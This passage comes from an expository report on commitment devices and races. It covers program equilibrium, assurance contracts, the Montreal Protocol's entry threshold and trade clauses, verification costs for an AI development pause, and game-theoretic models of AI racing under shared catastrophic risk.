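The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program defects and the player who submitted the different text gets at most 1. This avoids an endless loop because comparing two texts always finishes.

Tennenholtz extended this to any number of players and to any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Every player submits the same program, which lists an agreed action for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. With the payoffs in the running example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4 respectively. Patient players can reach the same lopsided result in a repeated game, but the programs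 achieve it in a single play. The programs also carry out punishments that their owners might prefer to skip when the time came.

Requiring identical text is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy of the program is enough to make the other copy defect. For this reason, Oesterheld (2018) thought in *Robust program equilibrium* that an equilibrium based on identical text was unlikely in practice. The condition is easier to meet in a treaty, because governments can negotiate one text and all sign it. Programmers working independently, or governments that each write their own pledge, can't count on their texts matching.

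A program can instead simulate the other program to see what it would do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another. Each program has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is about 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating. The method fails with three players if each simulates the other two separately, because every simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average and their number grows without limit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* offers a way to make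 the programs finish with more than two players.

### The commitment folk theorem

The same argument works without computers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which each spouse can hire a lawyer or act alone. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer has the same effect as signing in the table above, so neither spouse can do better by choosing anything else.

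Their general theorem covers every game with two players and a finite number of actions. For each such game, there is a set of conditional promises that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what he could secure for himself. The promises are voluntary because each player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

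The theorem covers some outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs cannot reach. Suppose two people want the same thing. If both fight for it, each gets 2. If one yields, the fighter gets 10 and the other nothing, and if both yield, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin for it would give each of them 5 on average. Programs that randomise separately can give them at most about 3.1 each, because sometimes both will fight or both will yield. Kalai and colleagues build the coin toss into the promises. In a simplified version, each promise contains a 0 or a 1, and the first player yields if the digits match and the second if they differ. As long as one of them picks his digit at random, the other can't change the odds.

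Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this result shows what players could achieve but not whether they will. The promises may also harm outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop can win customers by cutting prices. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

### Contracts that bind only when enough people sign

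An assurance contract is a legal agreement in which each person pledges a contribution that is due only if enough others pledge too. It would suit a case in Schelling's essay, where a drainage ditch costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two neighbours, so neither will dig it alone. If one neighbour paid $500 without a contract, he would gain $300 if the other also paid and lose $500 if not, so he would need to be at least 62.5% sure that the other would pay. With an assurance contract, he gets his money back if the other doesn't pay, so he risks nothing.

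A treaty can protect countries in the same way by taking effect only after enough of them have signed. In the earlier example of ten countries, holding back yields 4 if at least seven do it, while going ahead yields 2. A country had to be about 61% sure that each of the others would hold back before it was worth doing the same. If the treaty binds nobody until seven have signed, a country that signs can still go ahead and get 2 if too few others join.

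The contract is less effective if countries want to leave restraint to others. Suppose going ahead yields 5 once seven others hold back. When six countries have signed, a seventh gains by joining, since it gets 4 instead of 2. But an eighth would rather stay out, and every country would like to be one of the three outside, so all of them may wait. Raising the threshold from seven to ten would leave no room for countries to benefit from staying out, but then a single country could block the treaty. Penalizing outsiders is another way to get all ten to sign. If a country that stays out loses 1.5 in trade, going ahead yields only 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets by signing.

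### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* combined a threshold with a penalty of this kind. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which damage the layer of the atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the text issued by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), the parties first had to hold their consumption of these chemicals at its 1986 level, starting in the seventh month after the treaty took effect. Later they had to cut it to half that level.

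Under *Article 16*, the entry clause published by the UN Environment Programme, the treaty would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. The parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, also had to be in force. If these conditions were not met by that date, the treaty would take effect 90 days after they were. Neither eleven small states nor a few large ones could bring it into force by themselves. Countries that together accounted for more than a third of world consumption could block it by not ratifying, but no country with a smaller share could do so alone. Governments met the conditions in time, and the treaty took effect on the planned date.

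The threshold assured each country that it would not cut back alone, but it did not cover the remaining third of consumption, which the trade clause addressed. Under the original *Article 4*, parties had to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties within a year. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the substances to non-parties either. Parties also had to list products containing the substances and ban imports of those products from non-parties. The amended *Article 4* extended the import ban to further groups of chemicals.

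An outsider loses more from such bans as more of the market joins. Suppose staying out saves a country 1 unit, and losing access to the whole world market would cost it 2 units. The country is then better off joining once more than half of the market has joined. With two-thirds inside from the first day, an outsider would lose about 1.3 units to save 1. The threshold thus ensured that the trade measures would be costly to outsiders as soon as they began.

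Duncan Brack, in a chapter on the trade measures, notes that the parties could exempt a non-member country if its data showed that it was meeting the limits. The penalty therefore depended on what a country did, and a government that disliked the treaty could avoid the penalty by meeting the limits without joining. Brack also reports that the negotiators later disagreed about which of the measures' aims had mattered more.

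Nearly every country eventually joined the treaty, but its clauses were not the only reason. According to a 1997 OECD document, the United States banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists presented evidence of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Some governments may have wanted to cut back on CFCs whatever the others did. The clauses would have mattered most for governments that preferred to leave the cuts to others.

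### How a conditional promise can be empty

Suppose two companies each announce, "We will stop if everyone stops," and both carry on. Neither has broken its promise, because the other has not stopped, and this could continue indefinitely. These are the matching promises from the prisoner's dilemma, which are kept whether both sides cooperate or both defect. A company that never intends to stop can make the announcement as easily as one that wants to.

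A conditional promise needs a defined trigger to be more than a statement of intent. Participation by everyone is a poor trigger, because even the smallest competitor can release all the others by refusing. The Montreal Protocol specified a number of ratifications, a share of consumption and a date. Because the duty to cut depended on other governments ratifying, no government had to wait for the others to cut first. The promised action needs to be as clear as the trigger. Schelling observed that one can undo an opponent's commitment by showing that a phrase such as "proportionate contributions" is ambiguous, because nobody can then tell whether the opponent has complied.

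Others must also be able to observe whether a signatory keeps the promise. Program equilibrium requires no separate check, because a program's text determines what it will do. Governments can read each other's treaties, but they can't tell from the text what is happening in each other's laboratories.

Finally, a party must lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in deriving the power to commit from what a party would lose by conceding. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 2, so the expected penalty must exceed 2. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the penalty itself must exceed 8.

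The penalty's effect also depends on which defectors it applies to. If an expected penalty of 3 applies to every defector, T falls to 2 and P to −2, so each party does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. If the treaty excuses a party whose partner has also defected, the penalty only produces an assurance game, as before, and mutual suspicion can still ruin the agreement. Governments are likely to insist on this exception, because without it they would be penalized for defending themselves against a cheat.

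The parties may also release each other from their promises, as the third person in Schelling's house sale might. The Montreal Protocol made this difficult for its 50% cut by requiring a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, to set the cut aside.

Fermi and Rabi's 1949 proposal had a clear trigger and probably a means of detection. Pledges by AI companies to slow down if their competitors also slow down need a clear trigger and a means of detection too.

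### What each side will pay for verification

A country can't respond to a breach it discovers too late. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much two leading powers would pay to detect a breach in time if they had agreed to pause development of the most advanced AI systems. One example of such an agreement is the five-year pause in a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

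In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and they agree to a 36-month pause. In this report's notation, each country's payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries pay for inspections before the pause begins. If one country secretly resumes work and the inspectors find out in time, the other resumes too and both get P. If the inspectors don't find out in time, the country that cheated gets T.

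Let q be the chance of timely discovery. A country complies if R is at least qP + (1 − q)T, which means

q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The same fraction sets the discount factor needed for grim trigger, because in both cases a player weighs a gain now against the risk of ending up in a race. Here the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss two cheats out of three, though a country that cheated anyway would probably go undetected.

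If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m a month, and a discovery is useful to the other side only within w months, the chance of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−mw). To keep that chance at 32%, m must be about 0.383/w, so halving the time available doubles the inspections needed. In Gan's model, inspections lower each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than R − P, or 1.5, because beyond that it would rather race.

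The time available shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Computing power keeps growing (in the example it doubles every six months), so a secret programme that starts later catches up with the paused leader sooner. The table shows the result if the leader can respond at once:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of sufficient inspections | Payoff left to each country (racing pays 1) |
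|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

The agreement ends sooner if the leader is slower to respond. It lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its programme, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. A detection time that is short enough at the start of the pause can also become too long later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach are quick enough at first, but if the breach begins a year later, the cheat overtakes the leader before they discover it.

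Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, when so little of the pause remains that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable to both, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A cheat can catch up sooner when the rivals are closely matched. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months at the start, which is too soon for an agreement at the basic inspection cost.

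These dates show which conditions matter, but they are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and joint racing remains an equilibrium of his game even with good inspections. He also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as the other overtakes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If the payoffs depended only on who reached that level first, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

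The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. The payoffs above are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario behind Gan's simulations, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance. A leader that discovered cheating would then rather stay paused than race too, and since the follower knows this, no amount of inspection deters it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

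## Races in which all share the disaster

In Han and colleagues' model of the AI race, a team that cut corners risked only its own progress. In other races, one competitor's haste could ruin its rivals as well. A shared danger makes joint restraint more valuable, but it doesn't always give a player a reason to hold back alone. Suppose a rival is certain to race and has a 15% chance of causing a disaster whether or not we race too. Both of our options then carry the same danger, so only the prize affects our choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for companies racing towards artificial general intelligence. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush ahead even though they expect to lose by it.

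The argument fails if our restraint lowers the risk, either directly or by leading the rival to hold back too. Models of shared disaster differ mainly in how much one player's restraint can lower the risk.

### One choice, made once

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work) or to pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing such systems.

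The model has four variables:

- **The capability gap** (Δ) is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** (W) runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- **The cost of losing control** (C) has no upper limit. In a catastrophe both states get −C.
- **Uncertainty** (σ) determines how much a lead counts. The larger it is, the closer the contest is to a coin toss.

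"Pausing" here means taking every precaution, which slows a state down but doesn't prevent it from winning. If a state that pauses wins, there is no catastrophe. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this risk, so the 15% is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues chose it in light of surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance.

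Take two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that pauses alone cuts its own chance to 18%, and it lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the racing rival will probably win. The cost of a catastrophe then determines which game they are in:

| C | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
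| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pausing is always better |

When C is 4, the belief threshold for pausing is about 31%.

The general conditions need three more symbols. Let s be the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), let B = (1 − s)/σ be the boost a state gets from racing, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

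C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1,

and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

For the two equal states, these conditions hold from C = 1.59 and C = 8.86 respectively. Comparing them for both players gives four regions, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Preemption:** the only equilibrium is a race.
- **Trust:** both states pausing and both states racing are equilibria.
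- **Safe harmony:** the only equilibrium is a mutual pause.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion requires a clear leader. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses for any C between 1.35 and 3.56, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. Both race below this range, and both pause above it.

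The inevitability argument is therefore correct in the preemption region, and believing it can make it true in the trust region. Between equal states, the trust region is wide, covering catastrophes from about one and a half to nine times as bad as a safe win is good. A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.81 instead of 1.59.

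Two features of the formulas limit what one can conclude from them. First, Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and they find that a higher σ favours pausing. But one of the two states always wins in their equations, so a high σ means only that a lead counts for little. The finding doesn't show how states would behave if they doubted that there was a prize. Second, the 15% risk also sets how much faster a racing state moves, so lowering it to 5% makes racing safer but less useful. Equal states then need a higher C to sustain a pause than they do at 15% (at least 2.93), but the race stops being an equilibrium at a lower C (5.16).

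Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and new government institutes as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control, C, is rising. They don't estimate what any government thinks C is, so we can't use the model to tell which region the great powers are in. The model also leaves out time, which matters because a state that sees its rival slow down can respond.

### Racing and pacing over time

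Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When its capability is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the probability per unit of time that it strikes, given that it has not yet struck) grows with the gap. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its existing systems remain unsafe until safety research catches up.

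Until a disaster strikes, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profits at the rate r.

A firm paces when it develops at speed g, the speed at which the threshold rises. If two firms start at the threshold and both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any danger. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard rises as the firms get further ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this rising hazard in one number, the effective hazard, defined as the constant hazard that would make racing for ever worth the same. Two cutoffs then divide the possible cases.

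**The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β)**, the extra growth both firms get if they race instead of pacing. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing to each firm, and either can secure that value by racing, whatever the other does. So no promise to pace for ever can hold.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It is higher than the lower cutoff because a firm that slows down alone gets no relief from its rival's progress. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, a firm with a lead does better to slow down even if its rival never does.

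Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and expectations decide which one occurs. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so this range exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. When the firms are tied at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4 times a firm's current rate of profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 0.3448 times that rate. The table compares this technology with a safer one and a more dangerous one.

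| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

(The equilibria here are those in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and racing means racing in every situation.)

With an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms prefer to pace, but one firm can't bring about mutual pacing just by slowing down. If the leader starts at the threshold of 0.20 and paces while the follower races from 0.10, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader runs no risk, but its profits stay flat because the follower's progress cancels out its own. If the follower keeps racing after it has caught up, the leader has to race too. This plan is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from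 the start, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead.

The same slowdown would be worth about 0.37 if the follower began to pace once the two were level. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of this is above roughly 17%. If the leader is more pessimistic, both race, and nobody learns whether the follower would have paced had the leader slowed down.

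Once two firms are level, neither can lower the hazard by slowing down alone, because the hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead. If a rival were certain to race forever, racing would be the best reply however high the hazard, as in the suicide region. But above the upper cutoff, a profit-seeking rival seems to have no reason to race forever. If we slow down and it keeps racing, it becomes the leader, and a leader gains by slowing down whether or not we start racing again. So the first premise of the inevitability argument, that the others will race whatever we do, is false for such a rival.

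A race can also go too far for the firms to stop it. Under the pacing strategy, level firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, the wait would be so long and dangerous that they would rather race and take the profits while they last. In the example, this happens at a distance of about 0.65. Beyond that point, the firms' expectations of each other no longer matter, although they may have mattered a great deal to how the firms got there.

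Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It makes a race less dangerous, but it also raises the speed at which firms can safely advance, which leaves less to gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first. A higher hazard and more patient firms also favour pacing. But faster safety research doesn't always remove the bad equilibrium. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, some levels of risk allow a race even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

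Grim trigger can also sustain restraint, as it does in repeated games. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for a wide class of profit functions and a hazard that never exceeds (1 − g)α, it sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to a race. At such a hazard, the threat of a permanent race is credible. In Gan's model of an agreed pause, a very dangerous race undermined the agreement because the leader would not have carried out its threat to restart. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no threat is needed when the hazard is very high, because a firm that raced past a pacing rival would risk disaster for too little profit.

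Restraint that suits the firms may be less safe than outsiders would like. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care only about losing their own profits. For some parameter values, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Hidden progress

So far each firm has seen the other's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a detection lag L. Each firm keeps new systems in-house for that long before deploying them, and until then the systems earn nothing, endanger nobody and can't be seen by the rival. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race for L units of time before the other finds out. Even if the other then races too, the firm that defected keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as the race lasts.

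Their result for intermediate risks requires the hazard to have a ceiling, so suppose that it is constant above the threshold. With α, β, r and g as before, solving their equation gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats gains a lead of about 0.3, which raises its profits about 36% above those in a level race, just enough to offset the danger. Cooperation can survive slower detection when the technology is more dangerous, because the danger itself discourages cheating. Cooperation is hardest to sustain when pacing is only slightly better for both firms than racing, because even a short period of secrecy then makes cheating worthwhile.

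Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that can see everything may still race because each expects the other to. The model also leaves out accidents with systems that a firm has built but not yet deployed, which secrecy would make harder for outsiders to prevent.

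### Stopping for good

A firm that can only stop permanently faces a different problem, because it can't resume if its rival carries on. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this case. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop. Developing the technology is dangerous but having it is not, so once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep their profits. If only one has stopped, it falls behind while its rival continues to endanger them both.

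If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they can't race for ever, provided that the hazard eventually exceeds the rate at which further development raises profits. The argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond some level of technology, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, since going on would add more danger than profit.
2. A firm that reaches this level therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop as well.
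3. Both stopping is better for it than any continuation of the race, so it stops.

When the firms have perfect information, neither has to fear being exploited, because the other follows at once. But they are still rivals, and the technology level at which they stop may be high. In one example, the firms compete for market share, and the more advanced one gets the larger part. If their shares were fixed, both would stop at a technology level of 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. When shares depend on who is ahead (with the weight on relative position set at 1), every equilibrium ends between 1.9 and 3.5, with a chance of disaster between 44% and 78%.

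Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1, so a race would last one unit of time on average before a disaster ended it. Relative to current profits, a firm's prospects are worth:

- 10 if both stop now;
- 1.18 if both race for ever;
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If a firm expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop, stopping first means losing ground and staying in danger until the rival hears. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if the average delay in the news exceeds (hazard − α + β)/(rα). In this example the threshold is 15, which is fifteen times as long as the race would be likely to last, so only extremely slow news could keep such a race going between two firms that are sure of each other's good sense. Equilibria in which both stop also exist.

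If news travels fast enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though not necessarily promptly. Each firm would like the other to stop first, because it can then keep adding to its own technology until news of the stop arrives. Both may therefore hold out for a while, but the gain from stopping second shrinks as the delay in news gets shorter, and the time they waste holding out shrinks in proportion.

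### How much trust it takes

Fudenberg and Koh add to the same example the possibility that a firm's rival will never stop. Each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise races for ever. A rational firm always stops if it learns that its rival has stopped. Firms can stop in two ways, so two thresholds matter.

**Stopping together.** Two rational firms plan to stop at the same moment, but each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. With an average delay of 2, stopping on time against a rational rival is worth 10 and waiting for proof is worth 5.45, a difference of 4.55. If the rival never stops, waiting is better by 0.44 (1.18 against 0.74). Stopping on time is therefore worthwhile if p, the probability that the rival is rational, satisfies p/(1 − p) ≥ 0.44/4.55, which means p must be at least 8.7%.

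**Stopping first.** One firm stops without any understanding that the other will stop at the same time, and relies on the other to follow when it hears. If the rival is rational, stopping first is worth 3.24, which is 2.07 more than racing for ever. For stopping first to be worthwhile, the odds that the rival is rational must be at least 0.44/2.07, so p must be at least 17.4%.

These thresholds give three zones of trust:

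| Chance that the rival is rational | Result when the average delay is 2 |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | No firm ever stops, in any equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can still stop at once, and two of them cannot be certain to race for ever |

In the high-trust zone, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. At a trust level of 50%, this upper limit is about 4%.

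The inevitability argument is thus correct at low trust, even when both firms are in fact rational, because neither has enough reason to believe it of the other. At intermediate trust it is self-fulfilling. But the amount of trust required is remarkably small. A firm that is 80% sure its rival will never stop still has more than enough trust for the high zone. The reason is that racing is nearly worthless here, so a firm loses little by stopping in vain. A milder danger raises the bar: if the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, rational firms would never stop unless p was at least 38%. (The example breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that r exceed α − β, but all the payoffs remain finite and the formulas for the thresholds don't seem to need it.)

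### Why faster news can first do harm

In this model, faster detection can help or hurt cooperation. It makes stopping first more attractive, since the rival follows sooner, but it also reduces the loss from waiting for proof, which undermines the plan to stop together.

Suppose a firm thinks there is about an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational, and news of a stop arrives after an average delay of 2.5. If the rival is rational, a firm that waits for proof that the rival has stopped loses 5, because the danger continues until the news arrives. Weighted by the 8.3% chance, that loss is 0.41. If the rival never stops, waiting gains 0.44, or 0.40 after weighting, so the firm does slightly better to stop on time. With an average delay of 2, the weighted loss falls to 0.38 while the gain stays at 0.40, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, and neither ever stops because each will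 stop only after hearing that the other has.

| Average delay, at 8.3% trust | Result |
|---|---|
| Above about 2.3 | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never |
| Between about 2.3 and 0.56 | No firm ever stops |
| Below about 0.56 | Racing for ever is no longer certain |

When the delay is below 0.56, detection is fast enough for a firm to risk stopping first. Just below that threshold the improvement is modest, and at a delay of 0.5 Fudenberg and Koh's bound still allows a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever. If p is below 4.7%, no speed of detection is enough, because a rival that never stops can't be reassured.

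Faster detection can do harm because firms are free to wait for proof. If each firm could commit to stop at an agreed moment, provided the other was also committed, neither could wait for proof, and faster detection would only help. The result also applies only to permanent stops and to a narrow range of trust. In the pacing model, where firms can speed up again, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder to sustain. The finding is therefore a weak objection to monitoring in general, but a good reason to combine monitoring with an agreement on who stops when.

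### What the results depend on

All three models assume the players know the danger and agree on it. If they disagree, a firm may race even when it trusts its rival completely. In the pacing example, a firm that puts the effective hazard at 0.3 will race because it expects 0.43 from racing and 0.40 from pacing. A rival that correctly believes the hazard is 0.9 can't change that decision by offering inspections and guarantees, because the firms disagree about the technology, not about whether to trust each other. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about the cost of a catastrophe to later work.

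The disaster also has to destroy all of the firms' profits. If the disaster in the pacing model destroyed only half of each firm's profits and could happen again, a constant hazard of 0.9 would have the same effect on the firms' incentives as a hazard of 0.45. That is below the lower cutoff, so permanent pacing would no longer be an equilibrium. Firms that expected a government rescue after an accident would have a similarly weak reason for restraint.

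A higher risk can make firms stop earlier or later, depending on whether the danger continues after development stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, a uniformly higher hazard makes firms stop earlier, because stopping ends it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays permanently at the highest level the firms have reached. Stopping then only prevents a further increase, so a firm stops once its profit growth falls to the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. If the hazard is rising at a rate of 0.1 and the discount rate is 0.05, a firm facing a hazard of 0.05 stops when its profit growth falls to 1, while a firm facing a hazard of 0.45 continues until its profit growth falls to 0.2. TheSECOND firm is already so unlikely to survive long that a little more danger hardly matters to it. Warning firms that their situation is already desperate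 could therefore prolong such a race.

The proof that firms with perfect information stop by a certain point also requires stopping to be permanent. If firms could restart, threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race, and Fudenberg and Koh had not yet worked out which to expect.

Both of their models also give the two firms identical payoffs. In the pacing model with a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm with α = 3 instead of 2 would have a lower cutoff of 1. It would prefer a race to joint pacing, so the more cautious firm could not get it to hold back by being trustworthy. Roussel and colleagues do allow for unequal players, and a similar problem arises in the subversion region, where the laggard races even though the leader has paused.

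Finally, each model has only two players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI developers that compete for commercial leadership, each bearing only part of the danger that its own speed adds. The more developers there are, the harder each one races. In an illustrative calculation, three developers get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much they may devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. One developer's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If all the developers publish their findings immediately, they slow down to the coordinated pace without any rule, because none of them can get ahead and each bears all the danger that its research adds.

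## What experiments and past arms races show

The models of shared disaster predict what players will do if they know the odds and reason well. They include little about where people's expectations of each other come from or how often those expectations are wrong. Psychologists and economists have tested both in the laboratory, and in a few cases from the history of weapons, we now know what the other side was actually doing.

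### Competitors and the evidence they create

A player who always defects rarely finds out who would have cooperated with him. In *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, Kelley and Stahelski (1970) inferred from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that cooperative people think some people are cooperative and others competitive, while competitive people think nearly everybody is competitive.

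Their explanation was that the two groups have had different experiences. Cooperative people start to defect when their partner keeps defecting, so a competitor sees competition from everyone he deals with, including people who would have preferred to cooperate. He takes this as a fact about them and overlooks his own part in causing it.

Suppose half of a population plays tit for tat, the other half always defects, and people meet in random pairs for ten rounds. A tit-for-tat player sees ten cooperative moves from each partner of his own kind and none from defectors, so half of the moves he sees are cooperative. A defector meets the same mix of people but sees only one cooperative move from each tit-for-tat partner, in the first round, so only 5% of the moves he sees are cooperative. If he looked only at first moves, he would get the proportion of tit-for-tat players right.

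Other experiments support the claim about behaviour. *Locomotion in Social Dilemmas* (Van Lange and Visser, 1999) describes a 1975 study in which Kuhlman and Marshello sorted people by what they wanted from the game and matched them with partners who followed fixed plans. People who cared about both players' results cooperated with a cooperative partner and with a tit-for-tat partner, but stopped cooperating with one who always defected. People who wanted to beat their partner didn't cooperate with any of the three.

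The claim about beliefs is less secure. Even without bad experiences, a competitive person might expect competition simply because he assumes that others are like him. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, noted that earlier tests had left Kelley and Stahelski's hypothesis in some doubt.

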